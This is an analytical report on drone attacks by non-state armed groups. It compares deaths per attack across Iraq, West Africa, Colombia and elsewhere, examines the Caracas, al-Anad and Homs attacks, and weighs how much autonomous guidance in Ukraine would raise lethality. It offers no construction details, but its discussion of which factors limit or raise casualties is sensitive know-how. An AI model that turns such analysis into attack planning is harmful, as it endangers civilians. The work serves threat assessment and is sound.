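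Military officials believed these bombs killed "more than a dozen" people in all, which is probably too low. Iraq Body Count's *Thirteen by bombs in north Mosul* records 13 deaths in residential areas on a single day, 11 February 2017. Three more of the project's entries, *Two by bombs in Al-Dhubat, Al-Ziraee and Al-Shurta areas, east Mosul*, *Three women by bomb in Hay Al-Intisar, east Mosul* and *Two by bombs in west Mosul*, bring the total in the city to 20 deaths in eleven days. Each entry relies on one news report, so some may be wrong. But a surgeon in Mosul estimated that month that one hospital was receiving at least ten people a day with injuries from drone attacks. The officials may have been thinking mainly of soldiers.

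Twenty deaths is still a small number for so many attacks. Nick Waters, an analyst at the investigative group Bellingcat, collected more than 100 images of Islamic State drone attacks from the first 20 days of that February. Motherboard's *The Islamic State Conducted Hundreds of Drone Strikes* explains that the images came from the group's own propaganda, so they show only successes. If each image shows a separate attack, the drones killed about one civilian for every five successful attacks, and fewer per attempted attack. Haugstvedt's earlier study of 258 drone attacks by non-state groups found a similar rate of 0.17 civilians killed per attack.

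Most of the work went into preparation, and the trained pilot needed for the final step could have done very little without it. Rassler thinks the bombing campaign took at least a year of planning. The group controlled cities and factories, had captured large stocks of weapons, and ran its arms production centrally, with standard forms for pilots to fill in before and after each flight. Its buyers, including two Bangladeshi brothers who used their own technology companies as cover, got drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The sums were modest, thousands of dollars a month according to documents from Mosul.

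### Why the campaign did not reach Europe

Many analysts expected the Islamic State's supporters to copy its use of drones elsewhere. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2017), the private intelligence company Stratfor forecast drone attacks in the West but thought an amateur's attack would probably kill far fewer people than a shooting or a vehicle attack. It also expected the technique to be hard to replicate outside the group's core territory.

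In *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, Dass finds growing interest in drones among people acting alone or in small cells, but says that most of their plots came to nothing. In October 2025, Belgian authorities uncovered a plot to attack the prime minister, Bart De Wever, with a drone. A doctoral student in Britain built a drone for the Islamic State, though he meant to send it to fighters in a war zone. A man who planned to fly explosives into a Tennessee power station pleaded guilty in 2025.

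A supporter in Europe could buy much the same drone as a fighter in Mosul but could not buy the munitions to arm it. In *When Drones Attack*, Stratfor noted that non-state groups had until then attacked by dropping military munitions from commercial drones, and it expected the difficulty of getting or making munitions to limit such attacks. Someone without access to a war zone's weapons has to build a working bomb, which the London attackers of 2007 failed to do, and then make it work from a drone.

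Lack of information seems a less likely explanation. Channels that support the Islamic State have published detailed drone manuals since April 2024, and the group urged its followers to attack the Paris Olympics with drones that summer, but no such attack followed. Some would-be drone attackers may also have settled for a car or a knife.

### West Africa since 2023

The methods did spread to other wars. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) counts 245 drone incidents by armed groups in the Sahel and around Lake Chad between September 2023 and early July 2026. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out the most. According to *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever* (Serwat, 2026), the conflict monitor ACLED had recorded over 100 cases of drone violence by JNIM by February 2026. ACLED attributed only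 16 incidents since 2024 to Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), six of them surveillance flights.

These counts do not include deaths, so they give no rate for JNIM or ISWAP. But the drones' share of the killing must be small. AP's *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026) reports ACLED's figure of 3,435 deaths from militant attacks in the first seven months of 2026, or about 490 a month. The 245 drone incidents work out at about seven a month. If each had killed one person, drones would have caused about 1.5 per cent of deaths at the 2026 rate, and if each had killed five, about 7 per cent. (The two sources may not cover quite the same area, and drone attacks have become more frequent, so this is only a rough guide.)

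Drones probably matter most in this region when fighters on the ground attack at the same time. Lyammouri and Milnes used the documented incidents in a computer simulation of attacks on military bases. Combined drone-and-ground assaults made up 16 per cent of the simulated attacks but caused 65 per cent of the expected casualties, about ten times as many per attack as drones alone. The simulation depends on the assumption that the ground force can often complete the attack even if defenders stop the drone. In the 23 documented combined assaults, the ground force ranged from 10 to 300 fighters. Ground fighters therefore cause many of the deaths in what are called "drone attacks".

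### Colombia and Pakistan

Colombia has better figures, though they are inconsistent. UNMAS (2026), the United Nations' mine action service, cites the Defence Ministry's count of 333 effective drone attacks in 2025, up from 61 in 2024. An attack is effective if it hits a target or causes damage, according to Latin America Reports' *Colombia's top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones*. Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'* reports that, according to the ministry, drones killed 20 people and injured 297 in 2025. That is about one death for every 17 effective attacks.

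The ministry's count of 20 deaths can't include every attack in which drones played a part. The downing of a police helicopter in August 2025 killed 13 officers. In December, an assault on an army base killed at least six soldiers, according to Colombia Reports' *At least 6 soldiers killed in northern Colombia drone and mortar attack* (2025). A policewoman also died in July, and an explosive that hit a home in May killed a 12-year-old boy and his mother. Together, these attacks killed at least 22 people. The ministry may have left out the December deaths because the attackers used mortars as well as drones.

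Other official figures are both lower and higher, but all amount to less than one death for every six attacks. The army said in October 2025 that more than 350 attacks in a year and a half had killed 15 members of the security forces, or 0.04 per attack, according to the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA. Newser's *Drug Gangs Here Turn Cheap Drones Into Killing Machines* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, gives the military's count as roughly 400 attacks since April 2024 and nearly 60 soldiers and police killed, or 0.15 per attack. President Gustavo Petro gave a similar death toll of 58, according to Arab News' *Drone attack kills 3 Colombian soldiers*.

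The only figure for the Pakistani Taliban is a national total that covers all groups and weapons and does not separate out drones. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 1,139 deaths in 1,045 incidents in Pakistan in 2025. It attributes the country's surge in terrorism partly to a factor that does not involve drones, the Taliban's return to power in neighbouring Afghanistan in 2021. This led to more cross-border attacks by the Pakistani Taliban and a Baloch separatist group.

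### How the death tolls compare

*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) has the broadest count, with 1,122 armed drone attacks by non-state groups between 2006 and 2023. The Houthis in Yemen carried out 431 of them and the Islamic State 257. The Islamic State figure must be far too low if Rassler is right about the spring of 2017, since three or four months at the peak rate would exceed it. The death toll is known for 623 attacks, which killed 494 people, an average of 0.79 per attack. Two attacks in which missiles were also used account for 200 of those deaths: a Houthi strike on a military compound in Marib in 2020 and an attack on a military college in Homs, Syria, in 2023.

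| Attacks | Number | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks by non-state groups, 2006–2023, where the toll is known | 623 | 494 | 0.79 |
| The same, without Marib and Homs | 621 | 294 | 0.47 |
| Effective drone attacks in Colombia, 2025 | 333 | 20 | 0.06 |
| Drone attacks in Colombia since April 2024, soldiers and police killed | about 400 | nearly 60 | 0.15 |
| Bombings without a suicide bomber, worldwide, 1970–2019 | about 76,800 | about 83,500 | 1.09 |
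| All terrorist attacks in Pakistan, 2025 | 1,045 | 1,139 | 1.09 |

*Drone figures from Haugstvedt, the Colombian Defence Ministry and the Colombian military. Other figures from START's database and the Institute for Economics & Peace.*

The gap is wider when these rates are compared with those of the same groups' other methods. The Islamic State relied heavily on suicide bombers, and suicide bombings worldwide have killed an average of 9.66 people each, about fifty times the civilian toll per attack of its drones in Mosul. In Burkina Faso, where JNIM raids villages and army posts, terrorist attacks killed an average of 14.3 people each in 2025. These comparisons are loose because the averages include other groups, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

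Most of the targets are military. Haugstvedt could identify the target in about three quarters of the attacks, and about two thirds of those targets were military. In West Africa, 69 per cent of incidents hit bases, militia camps and similar positions. The Guardian, citing ACLED data, reports that the main targets in Colombia are police, army patrols and rival armed groups, but that attacks affecting civilians rose sharply between 2024 and 2025. One drone attack there in June 2026 seriously injured six children and an adult.

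### Why drones kill so few people

Dass estimates that a commercial drone can usually carry 2 to 5 kilograms. An ordinary car can carry about a hundred times as much, and a truck far more, so even 25 drones carry less than one car. Deaths don't rise in proportion to the size of a bomb, but the ratio of injuries to deaths suggests that small loads do limit how many people die. In Haugstvedt's earlier study, non-state drone attacks injured about two and a half civilians for each one they killed. American drone strikes, with much larger weapons, killed three for each one they injured. In Colombia in 2025, drones injured about 15 people for every death. Reports of American strikes may miss many of the wounded, but the contrast fits the idea that small bombs often wound without killing.

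Dependence on military munitions better explains why drone attacks are rare in Europe than why they kill so few people in Mali or Iraq, where armed groups have plenty of weapons. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a limited stock of drones, rather than a lack of ability, probably keeps these groups from more damaging attacks, because they have shown every advanced tactic but use none of them in volume. JNIM mostly drops bombs from its drones instead of crashing them into targets, so it can reuse them. The shortage of drones fits the sceptics' premise that acquisition is the hard part.

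But the same study offers some evidence that staffing and reliability also limit insurgents' use of drones. When the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist rebel group, helped seize parts of the Malian town of Kidal in April 2026, its footage showed only four drone strikes. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the low number to shortages of operators and equipment, and to unreliable drones. Earlier that month, two of the group's drones reached an army position, but only one exploded.

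The region's largest drone attack took a lot of work and appears to have done little damage. In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones, flown by 18 pilots, against a military camp at Gao airport in Mali. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate from Ukrainian training data that the attack needed a wider team of about 54 people and may have taken 20 months to prepare. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, and satellite images the next day showed no major visible damage.

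However, counter-drone systems engaged the attackers in only ten of the 245 West African incidents, so interception can't explain low death tolls there. Interception matters more in the Middle East. Worldwide, defenders intercepted 37 per cent of the attacks on Haugstvedt's list.

In *The Militant Drone Playbook*, a War on the Rocks article, Doctor and Walsh (2021) offer a political explanation for why militants so rarely use drones for terrorism. They argue that militants attack civilians to show that they are ruthless and determined, but a drone attack signals weak resolve because it puts the attacker at little risk.

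This may be part of the answer for groups that celebrate martyrdom, but leaving a bomb in a bag and walking away doesn't show much resolve either, and more than nine in ten terrorist bombings involve no suicide bomber. The article also says that the Islamic State only occasionally used drones against civilians, which is hard to reconcile with 20 deaths in Mosul's homes and markets in eleven days. And because the theory is about which attacks groups choose to carry out, it can explain why drone attacks kill so few people only through the choice of targets. If groups reserve drones for soldiers and equipment, as Haugstvedt also concludes, the average death tolls are weak evidence of how many people a drone could kill in a crowd.

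### What deaths per attack leave out

These numbers are compatible with the view that drones matter. In Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*, the security analyst Audu Bulama Bukarti says that drones make attacks cheaper, gather intelligence at little risk and reach military targets that were previously harder to hit. The Colombian police helicopter was one such target. In *Remotely Piloted Innovation*, Rassler (2016) expected an attack with a single drone to have low to moderate lethality, and thought it unlikely to have strategic importance unless it achieved something like a targeted assassination or got into a heavily guarded area. The Belgian plotters, for example, targeted a political leader.

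Drones also make other weapons more effective, and the resulting deaths are counted under those weapons. In Mosul, Islamic State drone pilots watched the streets and directed suicide drivers to their targets. At the start of the battle, the group sent about ten vehicle bombs a day and half of them caused casualties or damage, an American colonel told reporters in January 2017, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. As Iraqi troops learned to stop the vehicles and the bombs became cruder, the group sent only one or two a day, and one in six caused casualties or damage. So many attacks failed that better guidance could have helped considerably, at least for bombs that worked, but the figures don't show how many more vehicles got through because of the drones. Waters, a former infantry officer, thought reconnaissance was by far the greatest benefit that drones offered the group.

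Drones also disrupt armies and frighten civilians, effects that a count of the dead leaves out. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, said that on one day in early 2017 there were 70 drones in the air and the Iraqi offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt". A resident of Mosul described checking the sky every second after leaving the house.

Unlike a suicide bomber, a drone pilot can also attack again. At the Colombian rates of 0.06 to 0.15 deaths per attack, a pilot would need between about 60 and 160 attacks to kill as many people as one average suicide bombing. A fighter near Raqqa said in June 2017 that the Islamic State's drones bombed his side 15 or 16 times a day. At that pace, a small team could kill as many people as a suicide bombing in four to eleven days without losing anyone, as long as its drones and munitions lasted.

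Most of these advantages belong to groups fighting a war. A lone attacker in Europe has no infantry to guide and no stockpile for a hundred attacks, so a drone appeals to him mainly because it can reach a guarded target and give him a chance of escape.

Automatic guidance, which has developed quickly in Ukraine, would help such groups mainly at the final step, hitting the target. About 51 per cent of the attacks on Haugstvedt's list reached their targets, so perfect delivery could at most roughly double the deaths from attacks like these. Excluding Marib and Homs, the average would rise from 0.47 to 0.93 deaths per attack, still below that of an ordinary bombing. Colombian figures suggest a similar limit. The Defence Ministry counted 115 drone attacks on troops in 2024, of which 61 were effective. These estimates assume that attackers keep choosing the same targets and using the same number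 of drones per attack. Software might make a larger difference by helping them use more drones at once. At Gao, software that let one person control all 25 drones would have freed 17 pilots, but the group would still have had to obtain the drones.

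## Drone attacks on public ceremonies: Caracas and Homs

Drone attacks by non-state groups kill less than one person on average, but an attack on a graduation ceremony in Homs, Syria, on 5 October 2023 killed roughly a hundred. On 4 August 2018, attackers sent drones against a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking, and killed nobody. A drone strike on a parade at the al-Anad airbase in Yemen in January 2019 killed six or seven people.

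### Caracas

CNN (2019) reports that two small drones exploded over Caracas, neither close enough to kill anyone, and that seven National Guard members were injured. According to UAS Vision's summary of a Bellingcat analysis, the first drone exploded above or near the parade, and the second crashed 400 metres from the stage about 14 seconds later.

Most information about the preparation comes from a man who told CNN anonymously that he had helped organise the attack. He said a group of army defectors and others bought commercial drones online some weeks beforehand, practised on a rented farm in Colombia and smuggled the drones into Venezuela in pieces. The whole plot probably took longer, because a military dissident told Bloomberg, according to The New Republic, that he had met the plotters months before the attack and had seen videos of their tests.

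The plotters prepared well enough to get two armed drones into the centre of the capital, but they failed in the execution, which required hitting one man on a stage. This is the reverse of what the sceptical argument predicts. The organiser said the president's signal blockers came back on and set off the bombs too early, though he had an obvious interest in deflecting blame from his own group. Automation might have changed the result by bringing a drone closer to Maduro, but it could not have made the bombs more powerful.

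Juan Guaidó, then the opposition leader, suspected that the government had staged the Caracas attack, and John Bolton, the US national security adviser, raised the same possibility the next morning. US officials who had seen the intelligence later told CNN they believed it was a genuine attack gone wrong. David Smilde of the Washington Office on Latin America also thought it did not look staged (WOLA, 2018). Bellingcat concluded that it could not accurately attribute the attack without more information, according to DroneDJ.

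There is no good evidence that a state helped. Maduro blamed Colombia, but the Colombian government and the organiser denied it. The organiser said he met US officials three times after the attack, but CNN found no proof of those meetings.

The criminal convictions don't establish who was responsible either. Briefly's *Up to 30 years in jail for ex-MP, 16 others* reports that a Venezuelan court sentenced 17 people in August 2022, 12 of them to 30 years. Dawn's *Venezuela frees 131 prisoners amid post-Maduro transition talks* (2026) reports that one of the 12, Emirlendris Benítez, left prison in August 2026. She had always denied involvement, and human rights groups say her jailers tortured her. Caracas Chronicles' *What We Know About the Venezuelan Prisoners Being Released* (2026) found little or no proof against many of the people jailed for plotting against Maduro.

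### Al-Anad

The Houthis, the rebel movement that controls much of Yemen, had far more resources than the Caracas plotters when they attacked a loyalist airbase by drone. CSIS's *Yemen Update* says that video of the attack suggests a military-type drone of Iranian design, which points to help from a state. It counts six dead and at least a dozen injured, while the wire story behind The New Arab's *Top Yemen brass dies after Houthi drone strike on loyalist airbase* (2019) gives at least seven dead. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Low-Tech, High-Reward* (2019) describes a single drone that exploded above a group of senior officers. One of them, the intelligence chief Saleh Tamah, died three days later, according to The New Arab.

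DW's *Yemen rebel drone attack hits 'senior leaders'* (2019) reports that Houthi media said the rebels had targeted "invaders", while Yemeni officials said the dead and wounded included senior leaders. It is unclear how long the Houthis spent preparing the strike. The drone hit its target, a parade at a known place, so automation could have added little to the attack. The death toll was low for a successful strike with a military weapon, presumably because only a small group of officers stood near the blast.

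### Homs

About 2,000 civilians, most of them relatives of the cadets, attended the graduation at the Homs Military Academy. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024) on Syria describes at least two explosions near the podium after the ceremony had formally ended and senior officials had left. L'Orient Today's *Syria mourns scores killed in drone attack on military academy* (2023) reports that, minutes after the defence minister left, several drones hit a courtyard where families had gathered with the new officers.

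Estimates of the death toll in Homs differ by a factor of two. Agence France-Presse's *Syria buries dead after military academy drone attack* (2023) gives the Syrian state's figures. South China Morning Post's *Drone attack kills at least 80* and Middle East Eye (2023) give figures from the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, an opposition monitor based in Britain, and Middle East Eye reports the higher total of the two.

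| Who counted | Killed | Civilians among the dead | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN commission of inquiry | 63 | 37, including 19 women and 3 children | Scores of civilians |
| Syrian state | 89 | Not given, but 31 women and 5 children died | 277 |
| Syrian Observatory, interim count | 112 | 21 | At least 120 |
| Syrian Observatory, later count | At least 123 | Not given | At least 150 |

*Counts of the casualties at Homs. The UN figure covers only deaths that the commission could verify without access to Syria, so it is a minimum.*

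Nobody claimed the attack. Syrian officials first blamed unspecified armed groups with foreign backing, then announced strikes on two jihadist organisations, and finally named one of them, a Turkistani group based in the rebel province of Idlib. The Observatory suspected either the Islamic State or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that dominated Idlib and overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. Dass (2024) writes in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Drone Force* that HTS was "widely understood" to be responsible.

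Al Majalla's *Culpability over Homs drone attack shrouded in mystery* disputes this. The academy was 100 kilometres from the nearest rebel position, inside a fortified zone with radar, and the magazine's intelligence sources thought the rebels' drones were too crude to reach it. The government never showed any wreckage or footage of the attack itself. Al Majalla thinks the attackers probably launched the drones from government-held territory, and notes that rival factions on the government's side also had drones and motives.

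The distance doesn't rule out HTS, because its members could also have launched drones from government territory. Dass adds that the group had experimented with drones for about ten years, and that Russia had bombed one of its drone factories five months before the attack. The missing wreckage is harder to explain. The government also had a reason to blame Idlib, where its forces and Russia's hit about 2,300 sites that October. HTS is the most likely culprit, but the case against it rests largely on its capability and reputation.

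If HTS carried out the Homs attack, it drew on territory, a substantial budget, workshops and a school for pilots to prepare. The other suspects were also all armed organisations in a civil war. It is not known how long the attack took to plan. Several drones had to reach a guarded ceremony while people were still there, and they arrived after the defence minister had left. If he was the target, the attackers failed but still killed dozens of people, much as the Mogadishu truck bomber did in 2017. Better timing might have killed the minister, but it's unclear whether it would have raised the death toll.

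### Why the death tolls differed so much

Nobody died in Caracas because both drones missed, one exploding short of its target and the other hundreds of metres away. At Homs and al-Anad the weapons reached their targets, so how well the attacks were carried out can't explain why Homs was nine to twenty times as deadly.

The weapons at Homs were probably much more powerful than the small bombs that insurgents usually drop from commercial drones. Between one and three people were injured for each one killed, depending on the count, compared with about 15 in Colombia in 2025. A tightly packed crowd might also produce a low ratio, and without wreckage nobody outside the investigation can say what the drones carried. But the attack at al-Anad, which used a military drone, had a similarly low ratio of one or two injured for each death.

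The remaining factors are the crowd and the number of drones. The Houthis used one drone against a group of officers, while the attackers at Homs used several against families in a courtyard. Caracas also had a dense crowd, with soldiers standing in formation, so a crowd alone doesn't produce a massacre. With only three attacks that differ in so many ways, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

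Defences may have caused the Caracas attack to fail, if the organiser was right about the signal blockers. Defences did not stop the drones at Homs or al-Anad, although both were military sites.

### A drone attack as deadly as a vehicle bomb

By every count, more people died at Homs than in the suicide car bombing of the Iraqi embassy in Beirut in 1981, which killed 61. Even the highest count is below the 168 deaths in Oklahoma City. Drones can therefore match a large vehicle bomb, and they can do so at a place that a vehicle bomb might never have reached. (Haugstvedt's dataset lists missiles as well as drones at Homs. The UN commission says only that most accounts point to armed drones.)

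The Homs attack weakens the sceptics' premise that existing methods already work well. A truck can reach a crowd on an open street, but the academy was a closed military site, and the drones reached a crowd there that a truck probably couldn't have.

The Homs attack is much weaker evidence about AI. HTS's pilots steer their drones by watching live video, and there is no sign that the drones at Homs steered themselves. The final step worked with human pilots, so automating it could have added little to the death toll. The hard part was acquisition, as the sceptics say, because the attackers had to build or obtain drones that could carry a powerful weapon a long way. Homs is also a rare exception, since drone attacks usually kill few people.

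### Was it terrorism?

The Homs attack can count as terrorism under START's definition even though it hit a military target in a civil war. An attack by a non-state group needs to meet only two of three criteria, and an armed group that bombed this ceremony would almost certainly have met two of them by having a political goal and an audience beyond the victims. The third criterion is that the attack fell outside legitimate warfare, which depends partly on how many of the dead were civilians. Civilians made up 59 per cent of the deaths that the UN commission verified, but 19 per cent in the Observatory's interim count. The commission concluded that, if a party to the conflict carried it out, the attack was probably indiscriminate and might be a war crime.

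Homs would probably not count as terrorism under START's rules if a faction of the government's own forces was responsible. Al-Anad looks more like ordinary warfare, since the Houthis struck officers of an army they were fighting. Of the three, Caracas best fits the usual idea of terrorism, although nobody was killed. A small group with a political aim attacked a head of state at a televised event and, by the organiser's account, accepted that bystanders might die.

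### Could it happen outside a war?

A small cell in a peaceful country would resemble the Caracas plotters much more than HTS, though it would probably lack the plotters' military background and farm. An alleged plot in the United States in June 2026 suggests how such an attempt might go. Prosecutors say a group planned to fly explosive drones at a cage-fighting show on the White House lawn and then shoot people as they fled. A grand jury indicted eight men, two of whom pleaded not guilty in July (Smyth 2026, *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot*).

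According to the Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot*, members of the group had been in touch since about March. A week before the event, one wrote that $1,300 would buy the drones and explosives. Another said they needed five teams of three, each with one drone operator. DroneXL (2026) notes that the first charging papers describe guns and marked maps but no confirmed explosive drone, and far fewer people than the plan required. The later indictment, however, lists drones and explosives among the items the men had begun to collect.

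The plot never got past preparation. Daily Planet DC (2026) reports that police learned of it four days before the show, when a worried mother called them about her son. Software that flew the drones might have cut the number of people needed from fifteen to ten, but the group would still have needed working bombs, and the mother could still have called the police. The drones were also meant mainly to drive people towards the gunmen.

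In other recent plots, drones had a minor role or the target was not a public event. Police in Indonesia found a small drone when they uncovered a plot to attack the Pope during his 2024 visit, but Dass thinks it was probably for surveillance. The American and Belgian plots that Dass describes targeted a power station, a prime minister and a military base.

### Drones at the World Cup

People fly far more drones at large events with no known intention of attacking. During the football World Cup in June and July 2026, the FBI detected almost 1,600 drones around the 11 American stadiums and seized more than 700, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026). Ryan's *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response* (2026) also describes seizures and interceptions in Mexico. Officials announcing the American total in the U.S. Department of Transportation's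 *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026) described unauthorised flights in restricted airspace and reported no attack.

Most of the pilots seem to have been careless or curious. FedScoop reports that FBI teams tried to establish the motive behind each flight and seized more than 90 drones in Dallas alone. In Houston, prosecutors charged four local residents with flying in restricted zones, according to DroneDJ. In The Drone Girl's *700+ drones seized at World Cup* (2026), someone from the counter-drone industry described high-risk activity as "a small slice of the total".

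The 1,600 drones are therefore poor evidence of a terrorist threat, though they show how often someone can fly a drone near a packed stadium. The lack of an attack does not show that the defences worked, because there may have been no attempted attacks. Those defences were exceptional, with nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions and $250 million in counter-drone grants for the host cities and states. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* examines whether the United States will keep the network it assembled for the tournament or let it lapse now that the tournament is over.

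## Automatic guidance in the war in Ukraine

As far as anyone knows, people steered the drones at Caracas and Homs all the way to the target. In Ukraine, both armies now let software fly some attack drones over the last part of the route, so the war is the best test so far of what automating that part achieves. Most of the published figures are for first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that crash into a target and explode. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed.

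### How often human pilots hit

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most detailed count. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. The drone hit the intended target and exploded in 43 per cent of them.

Enemy jamming, which drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, brought down the drone in 31 per cent of flights. Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones each accounted for about another 3 per cent. In about 10 per cent of flights the drone hit its target but did not explode. Roughly another tenth failed because of pilot error, flat batteries or other causes. The team also turned down missions because of bad weather, technical faults or jamming, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent.

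This was one team in one part of the front, but other estimates are no higher. The Christian Science Monitor cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Front-line operators told her that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots rarely do better than 30 to 50 per cent. Besides jamming, pilots had to cope with delayed video, hills and buildings that block the signal, moving targets and the stress of being under fire.

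### What automatic guidance adds

Bondar's interviewees said that automatic guidance raises drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The study describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right only if the starting point is 20 per cent; from 10 per cent, it would be at least sevenfold. The same interviewees said that hitting a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine, which fits the percentages but isn't independent evidence for them.

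These estimates come from soldiers and manufacturers, and they count any strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit. A tank or a trench is likely to be hit, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

The other figures for automatic guidance rest on weaker evidence. DroneXL (2026) reports a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent for a drone from a company backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, but the number comes from a sales pamphlet that a New York Times reporter obtained. The official who spoke to Reuters in 2024 predicted a rate of about 80 per cent. The three figures agree closely, perhaps because they are accurate or because people in the industry have been repeating the same number.

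| Who gave the figure | Human pilot | Automatic guidance | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50%, new pilots as low as 10% | About 80% | An estimate and a forecast |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20%, skilled pilots 30–50% | 70–80% | Interviews |
| Jajcay, 2024–25 | 43% | Not given | One team's own count |
| Drone maker | Not given | Over 70% | A sales pamphlet |

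*Published estimates of how often attack drones in Ukraine hit their targets.*

None of the figures for automatic guidance comes from a controlled comparison. Units may give the new drones to their best pilots, which would exaggerate the benefit, or save them for heavily jammed targets, which would hide some of it.

Few of these drones were in use when Breaking Defense reported the CSIS findings in March 2025. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 of them the year before, out of nearly two million drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that early versions had glitches and that both armies were turning to other ways to counter jamming. Since then automatic guidance has spread. Trench Art, replying to Jajcay, argues that it has largely solved the jamming problem, first on short-range drones in 2025 and then on longer-range ones in 2026. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course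 of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units were using one company's autonomous drone by October 2026.

Individual strikes also suggest that automatic guidance helps drones hit their targets. A pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) described hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said it would have been impossible without the software. A New York Times account reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes a drone that lost contact with its pilots on the way down but still struck a building that human-piloted drones had missed. Nobody knew whether the strike had hurt anyone inside.

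### What the gain is worth in the formula

In the formula for expected deaths, automatic guidance raises the chance that execution works. If it raises that chance to 75 per cent, the middle of the CSIS range, the size of the effect depends almost entirely on what the chance was before.

| Attacks | Execution works now | Deaths multiplied by, at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV missions in Ukraine | 10–15% | 5 to 7.5 |
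| Highly skilled FPV pilots in Ukraine | 30–50% | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Drone attacks by non-state groups, 2006–2023 | 51% | 1.5 |
| Gun attacks in the United States, 2023–24 | 93% | No gain |

*The first two rows use the CSIS estimates. The others use Haugstvedt's and START's figures, and all assume that each successful attack kills as many people as before.*

Automation helps a great deal with FPV drones in Ukraine, where the sceptics' premise that existing methods already work well is plainly false. But it would increase deaths from drone attacks by non-state groups by only about half. Excluding Marib and Homs, those attacks would still be less deadly than ordinary bombings.

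Jajcay's count gives a rough upper limit on how much better guidance could help a competent team. Of every 100 drones flown, 53 reached their targets and 43 exploded, or about 81 per cent of those that arrived. Perfect guidance would therefore raise the success rate from 43 to 81 per cent, slightly less than double, and the remaining drones would fail because their bombs didn't go off.

A higher hit rate doesn't raise deaths by the same proportion if the extra hits do little. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, wrote that only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets and even fewer do decisive damage, according to the UK Defence Journal. Most of Jajcay's missions were against targets already hit by another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb dropped by a reusable drone. Fewer than one in ten missions did something only an FPV drone could have done.

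Yet RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* estimates that small drones account for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys. They can do this despite their low hit rates because Ukraine uses so many of them. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025. A terrorist with one drone couldn't make up for a miss by launching more, which is a reason to think that accuracy would matter more to him than to an army.

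### Coordinated groups of drones

Ukrainian units have also begun to use software that coordinates several drones, so that each one doesn't need its own pilot. People often call this a swarm, but Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says the word is overused and gets applied to any large Russian raid. Drones launched together are coordinating only if they exchange information and adjust to one another.

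The drone swarms used in Ukraine are small. Mezha, summarising a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, says that one unit had used the swarm software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight, and tests had involved up to 25. The software cut the number of people needed from nine to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes a reconnaissance drone that maps the route and bombers that coordinate with each other to set when each will strike. Some early missions overloaded the drones' communications.

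People still made the main decisions in these operations. Defense One (2025) describes the pilots' role as supervisory, and the software's maker says that humans approve the strikes. The company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that whoever assigns the task is responsible for making sure no civilians are in the area, as with artillery, and that the drones then follow preset priorities. This gives people less control than choosing each target would.

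Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. In October, Radio Svoboda ran an article about Ukraine's own forces under a headline that reads, in translation, "found it, hit it, already without an operator".

Armies keep people in control partly to avoid killing civilians and their own soldiers. An attacker who wants to kill civilians has no such reason, so he might accept software that an army would consider too unreliable. But he would gain less from it, because a crowd is easier to find than a camouflaged vehicle is to recognise.

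### What carries over to terrorism

Much of the benefit in Ukraine comes from defeating jamming, and nobody jams the airspace over an ordinary street or market. By Jajcay's figures, jamming and interference stopped about 37 of every 100 flights. If those flights had not been jammed and had gone as well as the rest, human pilots would have succeeded 68 per cent of the time. Perfect guidance would raise that to 81 per cent, increasing the number of successful attacks by about a fifth, compared with almost nine tenths under jamming.

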